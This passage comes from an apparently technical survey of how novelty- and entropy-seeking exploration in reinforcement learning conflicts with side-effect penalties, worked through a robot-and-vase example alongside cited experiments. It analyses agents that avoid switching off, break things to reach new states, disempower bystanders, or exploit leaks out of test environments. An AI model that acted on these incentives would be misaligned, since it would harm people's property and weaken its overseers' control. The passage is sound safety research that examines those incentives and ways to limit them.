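Random events make the comparison harder. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should not interfere with the person in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the others. It therefore has to compare its effects with what would have happened on that occasion, rather than with an average over all occasions. A simulation can replay the same random numbers for both agents, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do this in the real world.

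They tested two versions of the method in small grids. One used an exact table of values for the future tasks, and the other used a neural network to estimate them. Both sampled 10 possible tasks. The experimenters chose the highest β that still let the agent earn all of its task reward, or 90 per cent of it with the network. Unlike their earlier choice of the penalty weight λ, this did not require a hidden safety score. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, with 10 runs for the exact version and 50 for the network.

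| Additional reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Traps the box | Side effects, 2-coin puzzle | Side effects, 3-coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

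The agent with no additional reward never touched the sushi, so the interference came entirely from a reward meant to make the agent safer. The baseline removed the interference without causing more side effects. The exact version requires too much computation for anything much larger than these grids, and the network version still caused about one side effect per episode in the hardest puzzle, so these results support the principle more strongly than the practical method.

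### Empowerment

Empowerment measures open options without reference to tasks or rewards. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's next few actions can carry about what it observes afterwards:

empowerment = max I(A; O), with the maximum taken over all ways of choosing the actions.

A is a sequence of actions, O is the observation at the end of it, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This equals H(O) − H(O|A), the variety of outcomes minus the part that is still unpredictable when the actions are known. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes the two parts as variety and controllability. Static on a screen adds nothing to empowerment if the agent's actions don't affect it.

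In a deterministic world where the agent observes the state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states it can reach in the given number of steps. From A, the robot can reach any of the five states in our room in three steps, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits. With the vase broken, it can reach three states, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits.

| Situation | POWER, as γ approaches 1 | Average value of a future task, γ = 0.9 | Empowerment over 3 steps | Best long-run state entropy in one run |
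|---|---|---|---|---|
| At A, vase whole | 0.83 | 0.87 | 2.32 bits | 1 bit |
| At A′, vase broken | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Off | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

All four measures are lowest in the off state, but only the first three fall when the vase breaks. A robot that maximises empowerment never breaks the vase, because its empowerment is higher while it still can. An entropy maximiser with a fixed episode length gains nothing from being able to break the vase unless it does so before the reset.

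Maximising empowerment is not a safe substitute for an impact penalty. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it would give the agent a reason to interfere, as the future-task reward does when it has no baseline. Penalising only a loss of empowerment relative to a baseline would miss some damage, because empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not which ones. If the agent loses access to some states but gains access to as many others, the penalty may be zero.

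Amodei and colleagues considered the opposite approach of penalising empowerment. A designer might prefer that a cleaning robot never carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. A penalty on influence would discourage the robot from doing so.

They found two problems with empowerment, which measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, not how much difference the control makes. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes gives the agent only 1 bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. Somebody who writes down everything the agent does gives it a lot of empowerment, though the effect on the world is small.

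The other problem is that the agent can reduce the penalty by destroying its own options. Amodei and colleagues warn that it might break a vase to lose the ability to break it later. In the table, smashing the vase lowers the robot's empowerment by 0.74 bits, so a penalty on empowerment would reward the kind of damage it was supposed to prevent. Attainable utility preservation avoids this by penalizing losses of ability as well as gains.

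### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to keep as many future paths in use as possible. On this view, food and other rewards matter because they allow an agent to keep moving. The agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)], with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2, …

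H(A|sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in the current state, and H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the next state given that action. The weights α and β set the importance of each. With β = 0, only action entropy counts, as in soft actor-critic without a task reward.

This differs from state entropy. The robot that drives a fixed circuit through four squares scores 0 here, because neither its actions nor their results are uncertain. But the two objectives treat shutdown similarly. An agent in an absorbing state, one it can never leave, can only do one thing from then on, so it collects no more entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe the resulting tendency to avoid such states as a built-in survival instinct.

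The robot avoids switching off, but it does not reliably avoid breaking the vase. In a deterministic world with β = 0, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(γV(s′)/α), where V(s′) is the value of the state it leads to. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, a robot standing at B has about a 5 per cent chance of smashing the vase at each step and practically no chance of switching off. This is because switching off would end all variety, while breaking the vase only removes one action from the robot's future choices. The robot would usually break the vase within the first 100 steps.

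Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in several simulations, mostly with β = 0:

- **Four rooms with food.** The agent had nine possible moves and a limited store of energy, which it could refill in a corner of each room. Over 50,000 steps it visited all four rooms. An agent rewarded for food stayed near one food source for most of the time, and one that moved at random starved early. When its energy was low, the occupancy agent went almost straight to the food.
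- **Cat and mouse.** The agent was a mouse whose food lay in the open. It lured the cat around an obstacle and then ran to the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time.
- **Balancing a pole.** The episode was over if the pole on a moving cart tilted by more than 36 degrees. The occupancy agent swung the pole through a wide range of angles, while an agent rewarded for survival kept it nearly upright.
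- **A four-legged robot.** With no task reward, it learned to walk, spin and sometimes jump without falling over.

In the first and third tests, agents that maximised empowerment behaved much more predictably. In the four rooms, the empowerment agent alternated between the food and the middle of a room, from which it could reach many places. It rarely used the options it had, as the vase example would lead us to expect.

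The principle can also lead an agent towards noise when β is above 0. In a version of the four rooms where one room moved the agent at random, a larger β made the agent spend more time in that room. A larger γ made it spend less time there, because a far-sighted agent needs reliable access to food. Viteri and colleagues constructed a five-state example with α = β = 1 in which one action reveals how the world works. Every optimal policy that depends only on the current state takes that action only a third of the time.

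Kiefer objects that the survival instinct comes from how the simulations represent death. In the model, a dead agent stays in one state with no entropy. Physically, death breaks down the boundary between an organism and its surroundings, which raises entropy, so an agent seeking entropy should be attracted to death. This objection is strongest when β is above 0, since a dead agent still chooses no actions. It also applies to the off switch. Our robot avoids being off because we represented "off" as one unchanging state, and Dreamland reverses that preference by representing "off" as many states.

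### Other people's options

An agent may keep its own options open by closing other people's. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested a simple case with a pet that wandered at random and a fence that the agent could open or close. With β = 0, the fence was open about half of the time, and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it started. With β = 1, the agent left the fence open almost all of the time. The researchers describe this as a basic form of altruism. But the agent benefits only because the pet's unpredictable movements add entropy, so it would have no reason to let out a pet that always walked the same route.

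*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that maximise someone else's empowerment, which earlier work had proposed as a way to help people without having to guess their goals. In the simulations, an assistant helps one user while a bystander pursues their own goals in the same space. The bystander counts as disempowered if their empowerment, summed over the episode, is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. Empowerment is measured here as the information that the bystander's actual actions carry about the state three steps later, not the maximum possible.

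The experiment used 100 random layouts of walls and boxes on a 5 × 5 grid for each of four types of assistant. Each assistant was trained either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
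| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for 3 steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants disempowered bystanders in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another narrowed a passage with boxes and stayed in the gap. In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant left in place because the user never needed to go there. When assistants that inferred the user's goal could freeze the bystander, they did so whenever it moved near the user.

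The goal-inferring assistant had the highest rate, 96 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treats the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment-maximising assistant already allows for those movements, because it assumes that the bystander moves randomly when it estimates the user's empowerment. The definition also counts any loss, however small, so at a rate of 27 per cent the bystander lost nothing in 73 per cent of layouts. The experiments show that an assistant can disempower a bystander without aiming to, but they do not show that empowerment is a worse objective than goal inference.

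Reachability measures can miss a person's loss of control. If an assistant wheels a bystander through every room of a building in turn, every room is still within reach, but the bystander's own actions no longer determine where they go. Relative reachability might register no change, while the bystander's empowerment would fall to 0.

In 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, and someone must decide how much weight to give each person.

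## Resets, irreversible mistakes and what remains after pretraining

In the four-state room, every episode starts with a new vase, so any damage the robot does lasts only until the episode ends. A designer might therefore avoid the conflict by letting the agent explore freely in a simulator that resets, and subtracting a side-effect penalty only when the agent has a task in the real world. State entropy and the penalty would then never appear in the same objective.

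Krakovna's work supports part of this argument. On the podcast AXRP, she said that side effects would not matter in "a throwaway environment", where nobody will want anything else done later. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues separated harm during training, which they call a learning problem, from the incentive to do harm, which they call a reward design problem. They say methods for either problem only partly solve the other, but designers can combine them. For example, a penalty on risk may stop a robot from trapping or damaging itself, but it doesn't protect a vase that the reward function leaves out.

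Breaking vases in simulation may help later, because an encoder trained without examples of broken vases may not distinguish them from whole ones. A penalty that relies on that encoder would fail to penalize the damage.

A novelty reward gives the agent an incentive to break a vase, so the damage is not just an accident of learning. Leaving the side-effect penalty until deployment therefore solves the problem only if resets undo all the damage and the agent's later behaviour comes from the deployment reward rather than the novelty reward.

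### One long run without resets

Suppose the robot has a single run of one million steps in the four-state room, and nobody replaces the vase. If the vase is broken for a share q of the run, the entropy of the robot's state visits is 1 + h(q) bits, where h(q) is again the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. This is highest at q = ½, so the robot paces between A and B for 500,000 steps, breaks the vase, and then paces for the rest of the run. Breaking it with only a tenth of the run left would give 1.47 bits instead of 2, and never breaking it would give 1 bit.

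With discounting, the robot smashes the vase much sooner. If γ = 0.99, it does so after about 69 steps, however long the run lasts, because those steps carry half of the total weight.

A penalty delays the smash further. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the robot incurs a penalty of 0.5 at every step with a broken vase, and the best q is again 1/(1 + 2^(λ/2)).

| λ | Steps left when the robot smashes the vase |
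|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 |
| 2 | about 333,000 |
| 10 | about 30,000 |
| 20 | about 980 |
| above 41 | it never does |

As with entropy measured within each episode, there is a threshold, and it rises slowly with the length of the run.

With the stepwise baseline, the robot incurs the 0.5 penalty only once. If the designer averages that penalty over a million steps, λ would have to exceed 2 million to protect the vase. If the designer instead subtracts it in full, λ would only have to exceed 2. In a long run, how the designer adds up the penalty can therefore matter far more than the choice of λ.

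Removing the resets also reduces how much the robot gains from breaking things. In the building with 1,024 robot positions and ten vases, half of the 20 bits of entropy available over many episodes depended on breaking vases, because the robot could try a different combination of broken vases each time. In a single run, broken vases stay broken, so the robot can pass through only 11 stages, from no broken vases to ten. The maximum falls to about 13.5 bits, of which about 3.5 depend on breaking vases. The robot still breaks all ten, spending an eleventh of the run at each stage.

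These are the best plans for a robot that knows the room and the length of the run. A learning agent would probably break the vase sooner. With APT's reward, A and B lose their novelty after a few visits, and the agent has no reason to delay breaking the vase.

### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general result about exploring without resets. Reinforcement learning theory often assumes, as EVE and MEPOL do, that an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues dropped this assumption and considered every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate to any desired accuracy.

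Their theorem is about "asymptotically optimal" agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense if, in every such environment, the gap between its expected reward and the best it could still achieve shrinks to 0. The gap is measured from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if its expected reward approaches the best still possible there.

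The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches that of getting the maximum reward forever. Under these conditions, for any event, one of two things happens with probability 1:

- The event occurs.
- The event becomes inaccessible. After some point, the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to bring it about with a probability above some fixed minimum.

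If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

The proof considers an agent that tries some sequence of actions 50 times and then stops. Another possible environment behaves exactly like the true one for those 50 tries but gives the maximum reward forever after a 51st. The agent can't tell the two environments apart without making the 51st try, so if it never does, it isn't optimal in both. An agent that is optimal in every environment must therefore repeat every such sequence infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps returning. If each try has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 tries is below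 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving endless tries is 0.

A similar theorem covers agents whose gap shrinks to 0 only on average over time. Such an agent may keep rare opportunities for the event, but these opportunities can't make up a fixed share of its time.

The theorem covers any event, including breaking the vase. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore eventually breaks the vase or loses the chance to, perhaps because someone moves it or the agent destroys itself first.

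However, this theorem is not about state entropy. In an endless run of our four-state example, a robot can reach its maximum entropy by pacing between A and B forever, so it can leave the vase alone. Like the agents in the theorem, though, an entropy maximizer cannot dismiss an option just because it has rarely given good results. The theorem also gives no time limit, and no practical agent is optimal in every computable environment. It shows that a very demanding standard of learning is incompatible with lasting safety, which is a reason to choose a different standard.

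Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that stops exploring. A safe action always earns 0.5. A second action has a 50 per cent chance of always earning 0. Otherwise, it earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and earns 0, it becomes 99 per cent sure that the action will never earn anything. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent gives up. The agent isn't asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable. One of them recalls that as a child he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and never tested it.

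An agent called Mentee hands over to a mentor whenever it explores. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of handing over falls to 0. The guarantee doesn't cover harm that the mentor causes, so the designer has to trust the mentor. But the mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger, since people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because the sequences are complex and unfamiliar. However, Mentee sees only what its mentor would try, whereas reward-free pretraining is meant to give much wider coverage.

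### What survives fine-tuning

In APT, the task reward replaces the novelty reward, but the agent keeps its network weights, so it starts the task with an actor that has learned to seek novelty and a critic that has learned how much novelty each action leads to. Liu and Abbeel's test, in which they replaced the final layers with random ones, suggests that what the networks learned lasts at least long enough to affect the task.

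Such a habit could lead the robot to break real vases. Suppose the pretrained critic values smashing the vase at 5 and driving past it at 3, and a penalty in deployment lowers the true value of smashing to −1. If every smash moves the critic's estimate a tenth of the way towards −1, the robot breaks four vases before the estimate falls below 3 and it drives past instead. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the penalty in the simulator as well, after the novelty reward has ended.

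Krakovna similarly told AXRP that designers would probably tune λ in simulated environments close to the real one. Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, had asked about tasks that a designer might not be able to simulate, and she conceded that her answer was not very satisfying.

Fine-tuning can also erase what the agent has learned. According to *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023), agents may forget their exploratory skills because the task's training signal quickly overwrites the weights. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) found that while an agent learns the part of a task it meets first, its behaviour in parts it rarely visits can deteriorate badly.

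An agent that forgets how to explore has not necessarily learned to be careful. If the task keeps the robot away from the vase for the first few weeks, there are no breakages to penalise. Training elsewhere still changes the shared weights, so the robot may become more or less likely to break the vase when it is nearby. One could test this directly by pretraining an APT agent, then counting breakages before and after fine-tuning it on a task that has nothing to do with the vase. Liu and Abbeel measured scores after fine-tuning, but not coverage or damage.

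Many researchers regard forgetting as a defect and try to prevent it. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* replays snapshots of old behaviour to the agent at every decision. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the pretrained policy fixed. Like APS, it treats the task reward as a weighted sum of features and searches for the weights z that suit the new task. If those features don't record whether the vase is intact, no choice of z can express a penalty for breaking it.

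*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) compared fine-tuning the pretrained explorer with training a new policy from scratch while the explorer supplies some of the actions. APT and the novelty bonus RND did comparatively better with the second method, because their pretraining rewards differed more from the task rewards. The second method also makes the explorer's habits easier to remove, because the new policy has none of the explorer's weights and the designer can stop using its actions. Until then, the explorer can still make the robot smash the vase.

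In Proto-RL, Yarats and colleagues carry over the pretrained weights and also keep adding a novelty bonus of up to 0.4 per decision to the task reward, so the original conflict between the novelty bonus and the side-effect penalty continues into deployment. If the shards remained that novel for 10 decisions, the robot could gain up to 4 by smashing the vase, and with a one-off penalty of 0.5λ the designer would need a λ above 8 to outweigh this.

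Other researchers have objected to lasting bonuses because they can distort how the agent does the task. *CIM* (2022) notes that a state-entropy bonus doesn't fall to 0, so it biases the final policy. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar warning about persistent bonuses and mentions that a designer can reduce the bonus's weight over time.

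*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) instead lets the agent seek novelty only if it still earns as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. This constraint protects task performance but does not prevent side effects. Suppose the robot can deliver a cup on time whether or not it smashes the vase on the way. Both policies earn the full task reward, so the constraint allows both, and the novelty bonus favours the one that smashes the vase. Setting the bonus to 0 after pretraining removes this incentive, but in Proto-RL's case it also slows learning.

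### Exploring outside the simulator

A simulator also has to model damage accurately. If its vases are rigid objects that never break, the robot can push one off a table to reach a new state and then pick it up again. A penalty for irreversible changes would not teach the robot to avoid this push in the simulator, even though the same push breaks a real vase.

Training in the real room avoids this mismatch, but then somebody has to reset the room unless the robot learns to do it. Even with λ = 10, the robot in our four-state room would break about 60 vases in 1,000 episodes.

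Little published evidence shows how often this happens in practice. Two brief searches found no report of what a robot broke, or how often people had to reset it by hand, when it was trained on a coverage reward outside a simulator. Such robots may well exist, and the searches did not cover software agents.

The closest recent work has other objectives. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) includes experiments on real hardware where a robot explores to reach a goal. In the ground-robot environment, a state counts as unsafe if the robot can't recover from it, for example because it tips over, gets stuck or sets off a landmine. The method consistently reached the goal without entering an unsafe state.

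*SafeExplorer* (2026) aims to reduce falls while a robot learns, partly so that robots can continue learning without long pretraining in simulation. It reduced falls in simulation but has not yet been tested on hardware. The paper says complete safety also requires human supervision, emergency stops, hardware safety mechanisms and formal validation.

In both cases, the main danger is to the robot. Krakovna and colleagues described this limitation in 2020. A robot can stay upright and still break the things around it. An emergency stop could protect a vase, but only if someone sees the robot approaching and reacts in time.

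Test environments can also leak, and a reset restores only what is inside them. A coverage reward could make leaks more likely, because everything outside the test environment is new to the agent. If a test environment has four states and a leak gives the agent access to 1,020 more, the maximum state entropy rises from 2 bits to 10.

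## Ways to limit what the explorer may do

If resets are missing or incomplete, the designer has to limit the exploration itself. The methods for doing this differ in what somebody must know beforehand. A designer who can list the possible harms can penalize each one. Otherwise, it may still be possible to require that the agent can always return to where it started. And if there is already a trusted policy, even a very conservative one, the agent can fall back on it when exploration gets risky.

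### A budget for listed harms

Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, add a budget to state-entropy exploration. Their algorithm, Constrained Entropy Maximization (CEM), aims to

maximise over π: H(π), subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d.

Here H(π) is the state entropy of policy π over episodes of T steps, cₜ is the cost at step t, and d is the budget (a number here, not a distribution). In the experiments, an unsafe interaction has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0. During pretraining, the agent receives these costs but no task reward.

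CEM repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the states and costs.
2. Adjust a safety weight ω by the rule ω ← max(0, ω + η × (average cost per episode − d)), where η is a learning rate.
3. Change the policy to increase the entropy minus ω times the cost, and stop when its visits differ too much from those of the old policy.

The weight ω rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. It acts as the penalty weight λ, but the algorithm finds it automatically. CEM estimates entropy with the same reweighted nearest-neighbour method as MEPOL. The second step uses the actual, undiscounted costs, so the budget still refers to actual cost. The third step uses discounted costs, because the effect of a policy change on the total cost of a long episode is hard to estimate reliably. Yang and Spaan prove that ω converges to within a margin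 of the right value, and that this margin depends on how well the third step works. The proof needs a strongly convex objective, which they say may require adding a term.

### What the budget buys in the vase example

Suppose each step with a broken vase in the four-state room has a cost of 1, and d = 0.4. An episode in which the robot smashes the vase has two such steps, so its cost is 2. The robot can therefore smash the vase in 20 per cent of episodes and still keep its average cost per episode within d.

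The robot will use this whole allowance, because keeping the vase broken for more of the time raises the state entropy, up to the maximum of 2 bits. With the vase broken for a tenth of the time, the entropy is 1 + h(0.1) = 1.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for pacing alone. This policy is safe by the definition in the CEM paper, although the robot breaks about 200 vases over 1,000 episodes.

The weight that produces this behaviour is ω = log₂(9)/4, or about 0.79 bits per unit of cost. With d = 0 the robot is forbidden from ever smashing the vase, but no finite weight enforces this, for the same reason that no finite λ did. The weight would have to keep growing for as long as the algorithm ran.

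The robot also exceeds its budget while ω is still rising. If ω starts at 0 and never falls back to it, its final value is η times the sum of each batch's excess over the budget. With η = 0.1 and 100 episodes per batch, ω reaches 0.79 when the robot has exceeded the budget by a total of 790 steps with a broken vase, or about 400 extra broken vases. A larger η would reduce this total but make ω less stable.

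This is a serious limitation outside a simulator. *CEM* aims for a safe policy at the end of training. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses a stricter standard, requiring every policy the agent follows during training to be safe too.

### CEM in five environments

Yang and Spaan compared CEM with MEPOL, which maximises state entropy with no limit on cost. They also tested two versions of soft actor-critic with the same cost limit as CEM. One maximised only action entropy, and the other also received a nearest-neighbour reward like RE3's. Each experiment had 10 runs.

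| Environment | State dimensions | What the agent should avoid | MEPOL | Soft actor-critic with a cost limit | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicNav | 2 | a hazard in the centre | high entropy, over the limit | safe, little gain in entropy | high entropy, within the limit |
| MountainCar | 2 | going too far left | high entropy, over the limit | safe, clear gain in entropy | high entropy, within the limit |
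| CartPole | 4 | leaving a set region | high entropy, over the limit | safe, clear gain in entropy | high entropy, within the limit |
| PointGoal | 36 | a vase and several hazards | high entropy, over the limit | safe, little gain in entropy | high entropy, within the limit |
| CarButton | 56 | a wrong button, fixed hazards and moving "gremlins" | high entropy, over the limit | safe, little gain in entropy | high entropy, within the limit |

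Yang and Spaan present these results as learning curves, and the CEM entries describe the policies at the end of training. Maps of the agents' visits in the three simpler environments show that MEPOL covered the dangerous areas along with everything else. The soft actor-critic agents avoided the dangerous areas but also left parts of the safe area unexplored, especially in BasicNav and CartPole. CEM covered the safe area well.

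The weak results for action entropy fit *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024), which advises against maximising action entropy when cooperating agents have strict safety requirements and proposes rewarding new observations instead. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Entropy Seeking Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, using eight simulated rovers with a task and a collision limit. The rovers had about half as many collisions as rovers trained with an ordinary algorithm, and did the task about as well. However, the ordinary algorithm had neither the limit nor the novelty reward, so the comparison doesn't show what each contributed.

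More recent work still assumes that someone has specified the costs. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) maximises entropy under a cost constraint for a pole on a moving cart, where good coverage includes the speeds of both as well as their positions.

### Using the safe explorer as a guide

A safe exploration policy can also protect an agent that is learning a task. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a "guide" in a simulator or laboratory, where unsafe actions are acceptable. The guide receives costs but no task reward. A new policy, the "student", then learns the real task and gets extra reward for imitating the guide. This reward is larger when the student is less safe.

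The student normally chooses the actions, but after the first unsafe step the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. This works when a robot drives into a hazardous zone and can drive out again. It would not prevent the robot from breaking a vase, because the guide would take over only after the vase was broken.

Yang, Simão and colleagues tested the method in three navigation environments, one of which had four hazards and four vases. Only the guided student and a method helped by an expert policy that already knew the task stayed within the cost limit throughout training on the task. Agents pretrained with the same exploration reward and then fine-tuned exceeded the limit, and pretraining sometimes made them less safe. This is direct evidence that agents may lose safe behavior learned in pretraining when they are fine-tuned.

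The guide's exploration reward was the distance it moved at each step, and the paper leaves state entropy to future work. Yang and Spaan tried state entropy in PointGoal and CarButton, using different explorers as the guide. With MEPOL as the guide, the student quickly earned high rewards but was not clearly safer than an agent trained from scratch. With the cautious soft actor-critic guide, the student was safe but earned less than that agent. With CEM, it earned high rewards quickly and stayed safe. The comparison with MEPOL is slightly uneven because Yang and Spaan did not let the MEPOL guide take over after an unsafe step.

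The guarantee for the guide depends on the simulator having the same costs as the real world. The guide may ignore details of the real world only if they don't affect future costs, so a simulator in which vases never break doesn't meet this condition.

### Limits on every step

A cost budget for the whole episode lets many harmless episodes offset a few harmful ones. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) prevent this in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*. Each state has a cost c(s), and every step in a state whose cost exceeds a threshold τ adds c(s) − τ to the total violation. Steps below the threshold subtract nothing.

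Their algorithm also works backwards from the end of the episode, marking a state as potentially unsafe if every action there might lead to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. A robot rolling towards a vase too fast to stop is in such a state before it touches anything. In the version without a task reward, the agent goes where its model of the environment is most uncertain. Once the experimenters reveal a reward, the algorithm can compute a nearly optimal policy with little expected violation.

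The agent starts by treating every state as safe. Xiong and colleagues point out that an agent with no initial knowledge cannot avoid all violations. The bound on total violation during exploration grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 100 times as many steps may cause 10 times as much violation. Xiong and colleagues also prove that, for agents with a task reward, no algorithm that performs reasonably well in every environment can do fundamentally better.

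Even in our room, the algorithm needs many visits to identify an unsafe state. It classes a state as unsafe only when its average measured cost exceeds τ by a margin of √(2 ln(SK/δ)/n), where S is the number of states, K the number of episodes, δ the accepted chance of error and n the number of visits. If a broken vase has a cost of 1, τ is 0.5, and the robot has 1,000 episodes and accepts a 5 per cent chance of error, it needs 91 visits to B′ before it treats that state as unsafe. The margin is so wide because the theory assumes noisy cost measurements. With a sensor that reliably detected a broken vase, the robot would need far fewer visits.

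A more basic limitation of all these methods is that they only restrict harms that someone has specified. In PointGoal, CEM's agent avoids the vase because the cost function covers touching it. If the room also contained a lamp that the cost function didn't cover, the agent would have an incentive to smash it, since this would add new states without using any of the budget. Impact penalties were meant to cover harms like this, which nobody thought to list.

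### Keeping a way back

Designers can limit irreversible steps without listing possible harms. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) compares this to a skier avoiding a valley that has no lift back up. In the paper's definition, someone recalls the agent at a random moment, and it must then try to return to its home state. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy would succeed with probability at least δ.

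If home is position A with the vase intact, the robot can return home until it smashes the vase, but never afterwards. The requirement therefore limits time with a broken vase, as a budget would, except that the environment's own transitions determine what counts against the limit. Like a budget, it also allows some damage. Suppose the chance of a recall is 1 per cent at each step and δ is 0.9. A plan that smashes the vase after 230 steps is acceptable, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the recall comes first. Setting δ to 1 would rule this out, but no policy would qualify in most real environments, because some unlikely accident is always possible.

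A list of forbidden states or actions can't replace this definition. If an action has a 5 per cent chance of trapping the agent and δ = 0.9, the agent may take it twice, which leaves a 90.25 per cent chance of getting back, but not three times. The agent also needs a return plan that it can follow. If one of two exits leads home and the other leads to a trap, an agent that can't tell them apart isn't safe, even if it knows that a way home exists.

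Moldovan and Abbeel prove that finding out whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known or expected. Their algorithm instead uses a stricter condition that it can check efficiently. It finds the best return policy and a lower bound on that policy's chance of success from every state. It then finds the policy with the highest exploration bonus that meets the safety level, and repeats both calculations after each step.

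The lower bound subtracts a correction for uncertainty. Suppose a state has only one action, which either leads home or traps the agent. The agent assigns equal probability to two possibilities: that the action leads home with probability 1, or with probability 0.5. The overall chance of getting home is then 0.75, but the correction is 0.25, so the algorithm counts it as 0.5. With δ = 0.7, it would reject the action even though the action is safe enough. The guarantee still holds, but the agent explores less than it could.

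In grid worlds of up to 50 × 100 cells, including a map of Martian terrain, Moldovan and Abbeel's method explored better than methods that assume every mistake is reversible. Caution improved coverage here because an agent that gets stuck early explores little. The method is designed to work with any exploration bonus, so in principle it could supply the planning step in Hazan and colleagues' entropy algorithm, which holds the reward fixed for each round.

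The agent must start with beliefs that connect different states, or it can't learn that a slope is dangerous without going down it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses such connections to expand outwards from states known to be safe, with similar guarantees and less computation. It assumes a finite number of states and no random transitions. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* allows random transitions, but leaves to future work the return condition in continuous spaces and in interactions with objects, both of which a real robot would face.

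### A reset policy with a veto

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, replace the explicit calculation with learning. Their agent has a forward policy that does the task and a reset policy that brings the agent back to a starting state. Before each action, the algorithm estimates how much reward the reset policy would earn afterwards. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this estimate is roughly the chance of getting back. When it is below a threshold, the agent does not take the action and the reset policy takes control.

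The estimates are unreliable for states the agent hasn't seen, so Eysenbach and colleagues train several networks and compare their estimates. Suppose five networks estimate the chance of recovering from some action at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.4. The optimistic rule allows the action because at least one estimate is above the threshold. The realist rule allows it too, because the average is 0.52. The pessimistic rule blocks it because two estimates are below the threshold.

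If the reset policy fails several times in a row, the algorithm requires a "hard" reset, which in practice means a person has to step in. The number of hard resets therefore measures how often the agent got stuck.

| Test | Comparison | Hard resets | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
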